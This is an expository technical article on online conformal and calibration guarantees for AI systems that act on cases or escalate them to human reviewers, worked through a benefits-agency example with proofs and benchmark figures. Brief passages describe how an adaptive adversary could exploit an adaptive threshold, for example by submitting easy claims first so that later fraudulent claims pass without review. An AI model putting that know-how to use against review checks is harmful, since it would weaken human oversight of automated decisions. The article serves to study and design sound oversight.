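# Online calibration guarantees for AI abstention and escalation to humans

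## Acting, escalating and what an online guarantee says

An AI system that handles a stream of cases, such as insurance claims, X-rays or customer complaints, will get some of them wrong. A common safeguard is to let it decline the doubtful ones. The system *acts* when it handles a case without a person. It *abstains* when it declines to act, and it *escalates* when it abstains and passes the case to a human reviewer. Statisticians and computer scientists call this choice selective prediction, and they have proved theorems guaranteeing that the error rate stays near a figure the operator chose in advance. The older guarantees require future cases to resemble past ones. *Online* guarantees, which are for systems that take cases one at a time and adjust along the way, can hold without that assumption, some even when an adversary picks the cases.

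### The protocol

Almost every method in this area runs the same loop:

1. A case arrives.
2. The system produces an answer and a score for its confidence in that answer.
3. If the score clears a threshold, the system acts. Otherwise it escalates.
4. The operator may or may not learn the right answer afterwards.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) writes this as two functions: a classifier $f$ that gives the answer, and a selector $g$ that equals 1 when the system acts and 0 when it abstains. Two numbers describe the system's performance. The *acting rate*, $P(g(x)=1)$, is the share of cases the system handles itself. The *selective risk* is the expected loss given $g(x)=1$, which for right-or-wrong decisions is the error rate among the cases it acted on. A stricter threshold lowers the acting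 rate and, if the score is informative, the selective risk too.

The score can come from almost any source. Salem and colleagues use the probability that a language model assigned to the option it picked. Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

For example, a benefits agency might have a system that receives 10,000 claims a month and would get 12% of them, or 1,200, wrong if it decided them all. The agency promises an error rate of at most 5% among the claims the system decides, so its target, α, is 0.05. If the threshold lets the system decide 7,000 claims, at most 350 of those decisions can be wrong, so at least 850 of the 1,200 claims it would get wrong must be among the 3,000 sent to reviewers. The score must therefore concentrate errors in the escalated claims, where the system's error rate would have to be at least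 28%, compared with 5% among the claims it decides. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would be 12% at any threshold, and the agency could keep its promise only by having the system decide nothing. Even with a perfect score, which would rank every would-be error below every correct answer, the agency would have to send at least 737 claims a month to reviewers, leaving 463 errors among the 9,263 decided claims, just under the 5% limit.

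Deployments differ most in step 4. An agency that audits every decision learns the right answer for each one. More often, a reviewer settles only the escalated claims, and the agency never finds out which claims it wrongly granted. The kind of feedback an agency gets limits which rules for setting the threshold can work.

Commercial products already fit this loop. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes a Decision Index for "decision models", which return a probability for every option on a fixed list. Its illustration is a customer message about failed payouts that has to go to the billing, technical or account team. Let $p$ be the probability on the chosen option, and let $c$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The firm scores each question as

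$$50\,\bigl(1 + c - (p-c)^2\bigr).$$

The firm's score is a rescaled version of the credit a system would receive under the act-or-escalate protocol, averaged over every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. At each threshold, the system receives $1-t$ for acting correctly, $-t$ for acting wrongly and nothing for escalating. It acts whenever its confidence $p$ exceeds $t$, so its average credit is $\int_0^p (c-t)\,dt = cp - p^2/2$, where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The firm's score is 50 plus 100 times this average. A fully confident answer scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong, while an answer given with zero confidence scores 50 either way. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score peaks at $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it.

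### Why the model's own caution is not enough

A language model can already decline a question by answering that it doesn't know, but models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, with no penalty for refusing to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). It therefore measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

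Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November, puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), with figures from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

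These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so reading them as error rates across all questions greatly overstates how often some models are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers were 11% of the remaining 42%, or under 5% of all questions. Counting partial answers as abstentions, its selective risk is about 7%. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Argon, with 48% correct, gives about 4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the calculation also requires assuming that the benchmark's net score is the share right minus the share wrong, which fits the published figures for both Gemini models. Its net score of 48 then implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong, for a selective risk near 21%. Opus also answered far more of the questions, so its higher selective risk alone doesn't make it the worse model.

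Benefits agencies did not choose any of these balances between answering and declining. The balances came with the model and change when it changes. GPT-6 Astra stood at 50% in October, and its successor guesses even more readily. The percentages won't carry over to benefit claims, because the benchmark consists of hard factual questions and the firm has removed those that models had mastered. The concern is how widely the percentages vary between models. An operator who wants 5% has to add a layer outside the model that takes the model's score and sets the threshold from observed outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, call their version a wrapper because it works with any prediction method and doesn't need access to the method's internals.

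### Split conformal prediction and exchangeability

Many of these wrappers derive from conformal prediction, which outputs a *prediction set* instead of a single answer. The set contains candidate answers for one case and is larger when the system is less certain. *Coverage* is the share of cases whose set contains the right answer. When the agency can only grant or refuse a claim, a set with one answer is a natural cue to act, and a set with both is a cue to escalate.

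In the standard version, split conformal prediction, the operator holds back $n$ past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model. For each case, it computes a misfit score that measures how badly the right answer fits the model's output. For numerical answers, this can be the distance between the predicted and true values. The operator then finds the cut-off that a share $1-\alpha$ of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the prediction set contains every candidate answer whose misfit is no greater than the cut-off. The proof assumes that the $n$ old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so any of them could as easily have come last. The new case's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores (with ties broken at random), so the chance that it falls within the cut-off is $\lceil n(1-\alpha)\rceil/(n+1)$.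 With 999 past cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 950 out of 1,000, or exactly 95%. A poor model produces larger sets, but this probability does not depend on the model's quality or the shape of the distribution, which is why statisticians call the result *distribution-free*.

Without exchangeability, the middle step of the argument fails. If a new law makes this month's claims harder than those in the calibration set, their misfit scores will mostly rank near the top, and coverage could be 90% or 60%. Gibbs and Candès write that we should not expect the miss rate at a given moment to equal α under such a shift, or even to come close. In one of their examples, a conformal method with its level fixed at 90% coverage failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae's share price during the 2008 financial crisis, even though it refitted its model on the most recent five years of trading. They showed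 four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the example shows that the failure happens but not how often.

A threshold on a confidence score has the same weakness, even when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose that, among the claims it decides, the agency's system errs on 3% of simple claims and 11% of complicated ones. With three simple claims for each complicated one, the overall error rate is 5%. With equal numbers it rises to 7%, though the error rate for each kind of claim stays the same. Salem and colleagues tested fixed thresholds on three small open models answering multiple-choice questions. When they moderately shifted the mix of question groups, the thresholds exceeded the error budget for individual groups in up to 47% of trials.

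### Why nobody can promise anything about the next case

Theorists who give up exchangeability often assume nothing about how cases arise and let an adversary pick them. The adversary stands for whatever might happen, so a guarantee that holds against it also covers a recession, a redesigned form or a fraud ring. An *oblivious* adversary fixes all the cases in advance, while an *adaptive* one chooses each case after seeing the system's past behaviour. A new law resembles the oblivious kind because it doesn't depend on the agency's threshold. Advisers who learn which claims go through without review, and word the next ones accordingly, are adaptive. The distinction only matters for systems that randomise. An adversary who knows a deterministic rule can work out all its decisions beforehand, so it can do as much harm by fixing the cases in advance as by adapting.

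Suppose the agency wants to promise that if its system decides claim 501, the decision has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the claim turns out to be. Two claims can have identical files but different right answers, because the fact that settles the matter (an undeclared job, say) is missing from the file. If the system is deterministic, the adversary can submit whichever of the two claims makes its decision wrong, so the system is certain to be wrong if it decides.

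Randomising helps, but not enough to meet the 5% guarantee. Suppose the system grants with probability $a$, refuses with probability $b$ and escalates otherwise. The adversary knows $a$ and $b$ but can't predict the draw, so it submits a claim whose right answer is the one the system is less likely to give. When the system acts, its chance of error is then $\max(a,b)/(a+b)$, which is at least one half. Only a system that always escalates can therefore meet the guarantee. Prediction sets have the same problem. If no possible right answer may be missing more than 5% of the time, every possible answer must be in the set at least 95% of the time, which makes the set close to useless.

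Over a long sequence, the operator can do better by responding to misses. It can widen the prediction sets after a miss, and if the misses continue, the sets grow until they contain every answer and the adversary can't cause another miss. Adaptive conformal inference follows this approach, widening the sets after each miss and narrowing them after each hit. Gibbs and Candès proved that its long-run miss rate approaches α on any sequence, with a gap after $T$ cases that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

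That average covers all cases, including those where the set held every answer and the claim went to a reviewer. But the agency's promise was about the claims its system decides, and a strong enough adversary can make every one of those decisions wrong, however rarely the system acts.

A guarantee on the average miss rate is also weak because it lets misses cluster. At 10,000 claims a month, a 5% miss rate over a year allows 6,000 misses. All of them could fall in December, when 60% of the sets would miss, and the guarantee would still hold.

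Besides coverage, online methods can control *calibration* on average. Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives claims a 10% chance of error, about 10% of those claims are errors. A forecaster who randomises can achieve calibration in the long run on any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful for escalation. Someone who forecasts a 12% chance of error for every claim at the agency is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help the agency decide which claims to escalate.

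*Regret* compares a method's total loss with that of an alternative. For example, an escalation might count as a loss of 1 and a wrong decision as a loss of 10. Regret is then the method's total loss over $T$ claims minus the total loss of the best single threshold on some fixed list, chosen with hindsight. A typical bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so, leaving constants aside, the bound on excess loss per claim falls from 0.01 after 10,000 claims to 0.001 after a million. Regret doesn't limit the error rate itself, which can be high even when regret is low if no fixed threshold would have done well. Against an adaptive adversary, the comparison is also harder to interpret, because the adversary would have sent different claims under a different threshold.

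## Choosing which error rate to promise

The benefits agency promised that its system would make errors on at most 5% of the claims it decides. This promise limits selective risk, but it doesn't specify the period over which the agency counts errors. Keeping it may also require the agency to escalate more claims than its staff can review.

### Errors per case received or per decision

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) controls errors per claim *received*, meaning the share of all claims whose prediction set misses the right answer. Suppose the system decides a claim only when its set contains one answer, which happens for 60% of claims, and every other set contains both possible answers. A set with both answers can't miss, so every miss is on a claim the system decides. At 95% coverage, 10,000 claims produce 500 misses among 6,000 decisions, an error rate of 8.3%.

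Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the exact conversion for questions with two possible answers. Sets can also be empty, when neither answer fits well enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the miss rate over all cases and $\sigma$ the error rate among single-answer sets. An empty set always misses and a set with both answers never does, so $\varepsilon = P(\text{empty}) + \sigma\,P(\text{single})$, which gives

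$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

Empty sets lower $\sigma$ because they account for some of the allowed misses, on claims that go to a reviewer anyway. If 2% of sets are empty and 60% hold one answer, $\sigma$ is 0.03/0.60, or 5%.

The conversion is exact for exchangeable cases if the system learns each answer before the next case arrives and breaks ties at random. Earlier papers applied it to systems with a fixed calibration set, where it is only approximately right. An operator can estimate $\sigma$ without learning any answers by counting $e$ empty sets and $s$ single-answer sets among $n$ cases and computing $(n\varepsilon - e)/s$. But this estimate takes $\varepsilon$ from the theorem rather than measuring it from the data, so if a new law breaks exchangeability, the estimate can be badly wrong without any sign in the counts.

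The agency could promise a lower miss rate, and at a 60% acting rate it would need $\varepsilon$ = 3%. But lowering $\varepsilon$ makes the sets larger, so fewer of them hold one answer, and if the acting rate falls to 50%, $\sigma$ is still 6%. The agency has to plot $\sigma$ against the escalation rate for many values of $\varepsilon$ and see whether any point on the curve is acceptable. In one test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour method produced single-answer sets for at most about 40% of cases, so no choice of $\varepsilon$ could bring escalation below about 60%. A better misfit score can help, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes one designed to yield more single-answer sets at the same coverage. Replacing two-answer sets with single-answer ones at the same miss rate would let the agency act on more cases and spread the same number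 of misses over more decisions.

A system can meet a limit on errors per claim received by deciding fewer claims, without becoming more accurate. If the agency's system, with its 12% error rate, decides 4,167 of the 10,000 claims, picked at random, it makes about 500 errors. That is 5% of the claims received, but 12% of its decisions are still wrong. Such a limit can still suit an agency that cares about total overpayments from a fixed budget, but a claimant who receives a decision from the system needs to know the error rate among its decisions (the selective risk).

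Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, call the rate per case received *marginal* and write that selective risk can't be derived from it. The exact value can't, but an operator who knows that the acting rate is at least 60% can bound selective risk by dividing the marginal rate by 0.60. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies the same division to a version of ACI that counts each escalated case as a loss of zero. In the long run, the selective risk of this version is about α divided by the acting rate, which exceeds α whenever the system escalates anything.

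You can't always tell from a method's name which rate it controls. Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction from misses to other bounded losses. Khosravi and Huo list it as selective, while Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, list it as non-selective. Yu and Liu are right about the original theorem, which bounds the expected loss over all cases. Kotte uses the same name for a procedure that bounds the loss among the cases acted on. An operator should therefore check whether the theorem averages the loss over all cases or only over those acted on.

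### The period the promise covers

Khosravi and Huo sort guarantees into four types by the period over which they hold. The last column gives example contracts for the agency or its supplier.

| Type | What it promises | A contract it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | With high probability, a threshold set on past cases meets the target for a set batch or period | Clearing a backlog of claims that resemble past ones |
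| Long-run average | The average error rate approaches the target as cases accumulate | A budget for refunds, where only the total matters |
| Marginal-time | The promise holds at any single moment, averaged over imagined repetitions of the deployment | A supplier answerable for the average across many similar customers |
| Anytime-pathwise | With high probability, the bound holds at every moment of this one deployment | A cap that the customer may check on any day, with a right to terminate |

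The motivating example is a hospital whose AI assistant answers clinical questions. The contract says that at most 5% of released answers may fail a rule-based check, and the hospital monitors the rate continuously. A long-run average guarantee doesn't fit this contract, because later good months can't undo an earlier breach. A marginal-time guarantee doesn't fit either, because it averages over possible deployments and the contract concerns only this one.

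Marginal-time guarantees also become weaker the more often someone checks. If each weekly check has a 95% chance of finding the system within its limit, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. An anytime guarantee instead limits the chance of any failure to 5% over the whole deployment.

Even an anytime guarantee can't keep the observed error rate below 5% from the first decision. One error among the first 19 decisions already puts the rate above 5%, and a system with a true error rate of 3% has a 44% chance of making at least one. An adversary can make the first decision wrong, which puts the observed rate at 100%. Kotte uses this argument to prove that no rule that ever acts can guarantee the literal cap. Khosravi and Huo therefore prove a looser bound for their own method, which runs a continuous test on each candidate threshold.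 The bound allows a margin above α that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of decisions so far, plus an allowance for drift. A contract based on such a guarantee needs a similar margin, or a start-up period during which the cap doesn't apply.

Besides letting misses cluster, controlling the long-run average doesn't rule out vacuous solutions, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes. For example, a system that output both answers for 95% of claims and an empty set for the other 5% would have exactly 95% coverage without ever deciding a claim.

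Khosravi and Huo tested such methods against a stricter requirement, that selective risk never exceed the target, using medical and mathematical questions arranged in deliberately difficult orders. ACI exceeded the target in 135 of 160 streams. This doesn't contradict ACI's theorem, which doesn't cover selective risk or guarantee a bound at every moment. Conformal risk control, a fixed-horizon method, stayed within the target in all four live deployments they compared, but in one of them it acted on only 2.8% of cases.

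A very tight long-run average makes the system less steady when the claims are stable, which is a reason for the agency not to ask for the tightest one available. Suppose every claim has exactly a 5% chance of a miss, independently of the others. The number of misses after $T$ claims then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times T}$, which is 22 misses after 10,000 claims and 218 after a million. ACI with a fixed step size keeps the number of misses within a constant distance of $0.05T$, however large $T$ is. For misfit scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.05, that constant is 21. To stay that close after a million claims, ACI has to make its sets too wide after an unlucky run of claims and too narrow after a lucky one. The chance of a miss on the next claim therefore keeps rising and falling even though the claims haven't changed.

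*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that if the long-run miss rate may differ from its target by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, a rule can stay within that limit on any sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. Any rule held to a tighter order must do worse on stable data. The paper's construction runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the long-run limit. An agency that wants to treat claimants in March and April alike is probably better off with this looser limit.

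### How much the system must escalate

Before picking a method, the agency can work out whether its target is affordable. Let μ be the error rate if the system always acted, and let $a$ be the acting rate. Every would-be error falls either on a decided claim or on an escalated one. If the agency keeps its promise, errors on decided claims make up at most $\alpha a$ of all claims. Would-be errors on escalated claims make up at most $1-a$, and they reach that figure only in the best case, when the system escalates nothing but errors. So $\mu \le \alpha a + (1 - a)$, and therefore

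$$1 - a \;\ge\; \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

With μ at 12% and α at 5%, the agency must send at least 7.4% of claims to reviewers, or 737 a month, even with a perfect score. If a new law raises μ to 25%, the minimum rises to 21%, or 2,105 claims. The argument only counts errors, so it applies to every method and to any sequence of claims, including one chosen by an adversary. By the same argument, if reviewers can take only 15% of claims, the lowest selective risk the agency can promise after the new law is (0.25 − 0.15)/0.85, or 11.8%.

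The agency has to estimate μ from claims whose right answers it knows, and a small sample leaves the minimum escalation rate uncertain. If it audits 1,000 claims and observes a 12% error rate, then under Kotte's margin it can be 95% confident only that it must escalate at least 3.3% of claims. With 10,000 audited claims, that figure rises to 6.1%.

Kotte compared the minimum escalation rate with observed escalation for six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names from text, answering factual and multiple-choice questions, and filling in structured records. μ exceeded α in 159 combinations of model, dataset and target. None of the 35 certified thresholds among them escalated less than the minimum, and neither did an ideal selector that knew which answers were wrong. Since the minimum is a theorem, this was mainly a check on the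 software. The audit also showed that $1 - \alpha/\mu$, a formula easy to mistake for the minimum, is much too high as a minimum for selective risk. The ideal selector escalated less than this formula gives in 156 of the 159 combinations. The formula, which gives 58% for the agency, applies when claims are escalated at random and errors are counted per claim received.

How far real systems sit above the minimum matters more to the agency. In Kotte's original run, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered trivia questions with a target of 20% errors:

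| Model size | Error rate if always acting | Minimum escalation | Observed escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| 7 billion | 45% | 31% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 34% | 18% | 27% |

The gap can be far larger. With a 10% target, the 14-billion-parameter model had to escalate 99% of the questions, although the minimum was 27%. These are small, older models, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a current model would need, but the comparison shows why the agency shouldn't budget for only the minimum.

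Part of the gap is a safety margin for the limited calibration data, and the rest arises because the score ranks errors imperfectly. A score unrelated to correctness leaves the error rate at μ whatever the threshold, so when μ exceeds α the system must escalate everything. The same μ can therefore lead to any escalation rate from the minimum up to 100%, depending on how well the score ranks errors.

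Some scores are nearly useless. Kotte measured how often each score ranked a better answer above a worse one, where 50% is no better than chance. A common score, the model's average margin between its first and second choice of word, got 49% on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. A score based on asking the model ten more times and counting agreement got 60% on those questions and 82% on trivia.

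Losses that allow partial credit can also push the lowest achievable escalation rate above the formula's minimum. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average is 0.5. With a target of 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of one third, but even a perfect score has to escalate half the cases because too few of them carry the full loss of 1.

At targets of 20% or lower, Kotte could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, even with the most powerful of three statistical tests. Seventy-two of the 80 came from the structured-records task, where the models rarely erred. For most of the uncertified combinations, the first thing to try is a better model or a looser target, since a more powerful test can't reduce μ.

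A target that was practical before a shift can require too much escalation after it. In 16 trials, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, always with a target of 10%. On the new data, μ was between 40% and 84%, so the minimum escalation rate was at least 33%. The fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 trials, and in the other two the system acted on almost nothing.

Kotte reports 14 misses for ACI as well, but that result is little evidence about ACI because the update rule as printed *lowers* the confidence threshold after an error, so the system acts more often when it should act less. The results fit that mistake, since in one trial the system acted on 99% of cases and got about half of them wrong. With the sign corrected, ACI would push errors per case received towards 10%, though its selective risk would still be higher.

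### Certifying risk, acting rate and usefulness together

A system can keep its selective risk low by deciding very few cases, so the agency may also want to promise a minimum acting rate. Yu and Liu certify both at once, along with a lower bound on usefulness, which they define as $E[Av - c(1-A)]$. Here $A$ is 1 when the system acts and 0 when it escalates, $v$ is the value of a decision, and $c$ is the penalty for an escalation.

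The operator divides past cases into three parts, trains the model on the first, and uses the second to draw up a finite list of candidate settings. It then tests every candidate on the third part, which it uses only once. Selective risk is hard to bound directly because it is a ratio, $E[AL]/E[A]$, whose numerator and denominator are both uncertain. Here $L$ is the loss, and $A$ is 1 when the system acts and 0 when it abstains. Yu and Liu instead average $A(L-\alpha)$ over all the test cases. If the system sometimes acts, the expected value of $A(L-\alpha)$ is zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most $\alpha$.

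A candidate passes if the average plus a margin for sampling error is at most zero and a lower confidence bound on its acting rate clears the promised floor. The procedure picks the passing candidate with the highest certified usefulness, or reports that the target is infeasible if none passes. In a stress test on synthetic data, it reported infeasibility in 330 of 480 runs and violated none of the promised limits in the other 150.

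Suppose the agency's test set holds 10,000 audited claims, its list has 35 candidate settings, and the allowed chance of failure is 5%. A setting at which the AI decides 70% of the claims would need an observed error rate of about 3.6% or less to be certified for a 5% error rate. A simpler bound that ignores how much the losses vary would require about 2.8% or less.

The advantage over the simpler bound depends on the data. On one image-labelling dataset, Yu and Liu certified an acting rate 22 percentage points higher than the simpler bound allowed. On another, where the losses varied more and the test sample was smaller, the simpler bound did better by about 4 points.

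The theorem assumes that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Losses must have a known upper limit, and the operator must fix the model, the score, the candidates and the targets before looking at the test part. With $m$ candidates, an acting-rate floor $\pi_{\min}$ and an allowed chance of failure $\delta$, the test part needs at least $32\log(32m/\delta)/\pi_{\min}$ cases. For a floor of 60%, the agency would need about 534 cases, although a sample that small would leave a wide margin for sampling error.

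One part of the theorem would give this agency no guarantee. It compares the chosen setting with the best setting that acts on at least twice the promised floor and meets the risk target by a margin, whether or not that setting passed. Twice this agency's floor is 120% of claims, so no setting qualifies. The agency would still know that its setting is nearly as useful as the best candidate that passed.

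In Khosravi and Huo's terms, this is a fixed-horizon promise about selective risk, and Yu and Liu do not say that it holds under distribution shift. If a new law changes the mix of claims, the agency loses all three guarantees and has to audit a fresh sample before it can certify a setting again.

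## Adjusting the threshold when every outcome becomes known

If the agency audits every claim and learns the right answer before the next claim arrives, the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) holds on any sequence of claims. The proof takes a few lines.

### The update rule and its proof

ACI sets its cut-off in the same way as split conformal prediction, but it replaces the fixed α with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every case. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the prediction set for case $t$ missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. The update is

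$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers the level by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ and a hit raises it by $\gamma\alpha$. The lower the level, the larger the next set. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments. With a 5% target, a miss then lowers the level by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 hits to cancel one miss.

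The level can leave the range from 0 to 1, but it stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When the level is below 0, the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. When it is above 1, the set is empty. Each step is smaller than $\gamma$, so the level could get below $-\gamma$ only by falling when it was already negative. It falls only after a miss, and a set that contains every answer can't miss. An empty set always misses, so a level above 1 falls at the next step and can't rise past $1+\gamma$.

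The system sends a claim to a reviewer when its set contains both answers. Enough misses push the level below zero, where every set contains both answers, so the system escalates everything until hits bring the level back up. The guarantee depends on this step, and the proof would fail for a system with nobody to escalate to. The proof also counts every escalated claim as a hit, whatever the reviewer decides.

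The rest is arithmetic. Adding up the updates for cases 1 to $T$ gives $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma(\alpha T - \sum \mathrm{err}_t)$, and therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This argument doesn't use probability. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) reuses it for logged decisions and notes that it needs no assumptions about the distribution, such as exchangeability or stationarity.

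The agency can run the update without auditing every claim if there are two possible answers and the list of past scores is fixed. A set with both answers is then always a hit, and an empty set is always a miss. The agency only needs to audit the claims that the system decides, but nobody would otherwise check those.

### What the bound is worth

With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound is $191/T$, which is 19 percentage points after 1,000 claims and 1.9 points after 10,000. The bound alone would allow a miss rate of 24% after 1,000 claims.

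The true limit on excess misses is much tighter, because the level starts near the bottom of its range and can't fall far. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for it. With these settings, misses never exceed 5% of the claims so far by more than 11, so the miss rate after 1,000 claims is at most 6.1%. The figure of 191 comes from the opposite case, where misses are too rare. If the first 3,800 claims are all hits, the level climbs from 0.05 to 1, and by then the system has made 190 fewer misses than the target allows.

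A larger step improves the bound, but it makes the threshold unstable and escalation less dependent on the claims themselves. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound is $20/T$, or 2 percentage points after 1,000 claims and 0.2 after 10,000. But one miss lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a second miss straight afterwards lowers it to −0.045, so the system escalates the next 18 claims whatever they contain. With $\gamma = 0.005$, it would take 11 misses in a row to make the level negative. With $\gamma = 1$, the bound is about $2/T$, but a single miss triggers 18 escalations.

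The same lemma limits how tightly misses can cluster. In any window of $w$ claims, the number of misses beyond $\alpha w$ equals the fall in the level across the window divided by $\gamma$. The level can fall by at most $1+2\gamma$, so the excess is at most $(1+2\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 202 for $\gamma = 0.005$. A month of 10,000 claims can contain at most 702 misses, compared with the 6,000 that a long-run guarantee alone could allow.

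The limit is weak over shorter periods. It allows about 212 misses in a row, nearly half a working day's claims. For that to happen, the level must first climb close to 1, which requires thousands of claims that fit the model unusually well. The agency is therefore most exposed after a long run of such claims, which someone planning a fraud could create by submitting easy claims first.

If the agency only minds having too many misses, it can cap the level at, say, 0.1. The argument about windows still holds, and the excess in any window is then at most 21. However, the system escalates more claims than necessary in quiet periods, and the miss rate may settle below 5%.

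Liu studies a stricter rule, under which total misses may never exceed $\alpha t$, rounded down, after any number of claims $t$. The system can meet this rule on any sequence by outputting the full set whenever one more miss would exceed this limit. With a 5% target, that means escalating the first 19 claims. A literal cap is possible here because escalated claims count in the total, whereas the earlier proof that nobody can guarantee one was about errors as a share of *decisions*.

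The guard makes the sets larger even when the claims are stable and the operator knows their distribution exactly, because chance alone would sometimes break the quota. Liu proves a lower bound on the total extra set size that any rule needs over $T$ cases, under smoothness conditions on the trade-off between size and misses. The minimum grows like $\log T$ if only the total on one date known in advance matters. It grows like $T^{1/3}$ if the expected total has to stay low on every date, and like $\sqrt{T}$ if the operator looks back and picks the worst moment of each run. The extra size per case shrinks towards zero under all three measures. In Liu's experiments on Californian house prices, with a 10% target, unguarded ACI broke the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding the guard removed every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one prediction model and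 4.1% longer with another.

### How ACI did on share prices and election results

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the same share prices on which the fixed 90% method had failed. The outcome for each day was the square of that day's return, and the misfit score was the gap between this outcome and a standard model's prediction, divided by the prediction. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, or about two years.

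With ACI, coverage stayed within the range expected if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing. ACI did well on all twelve stocks, not just the four the authors chose to show.

The theorem doesn't explain this result, because it would have allowed 252 misses in a 500-day window, or about 50% coverage. ACI did much better because the scores drifted slowly enough for small steps to keep up. When Gibbs and Candès used the raw gap as the score, without dividing by the prediction, ACI's coverage swung much more widely. Raw gaps grow in turbulent markets, so the right cut-off moves faster, and a larger step only partly fixes this.

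In a second test, they predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%. No one tried to defeat the rule in either test.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the typical gap at a single moment, but only by assuming that a slowly changing hidden state produces the cases and that the function setting the cut-off never changes. Their bound is smallest when the step is proportional to the square root of the speed at which the ideal level moves. By that formula, $\gamma = 0.005$ suits an ideal level that moves by about 0.125 over 10,000 claims. Even in their most favourable case, the bound then allows a typical gap of 7 percentage points, which is more than the agency's 5% target.

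### Meeting the target without looking at the claims

The system in the earlier example, which meets its coverage target without deciding any claim, can also follow a fixed schedule. It outputs 19 full sets, then one empty set, and repeats. Its miss count always differs from 5% of the claims by less than one, so the gap between its miss rate and 5% is below $1/T$ after $T$ claims. ACI's bound with $\gamma = 0.005$ is 191 times as large. The schedule also satisfies Liu's hard quota, though it ignores the data.

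Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, use this kind of alternation to show that a rule can reach the target whatever the data. The agency therefore can't use a proof of long-run coverage to judge whether a method is any good. ACI is better than the schedule because it responds to misfit scores, but that advantage doesn't appear in its theorem. Later work adds a second requirement, such as a threshold that settles down, low regret, short intervals, or coverage near the target at every moment, and each of these involves a tradeoff.

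### Changing the step size

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, start from a weakness of ACI on stable data. They adjust the cut-off itself, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. If the step size is fixed, the cut-off never settles, even when all cases are independent draws from one distribution. With probability one, it will infinitely often be so low that the next set is certain to miss, and infinitely often so high that the next set is certain to hit. This happens because a long enough run of hits or misses eventually occurs and pushes the cut-off to either extreme. Such runs can be extremely rare when the step is small, so the result matters more as a proof that the method never converges than as a prediction of problems in practice.

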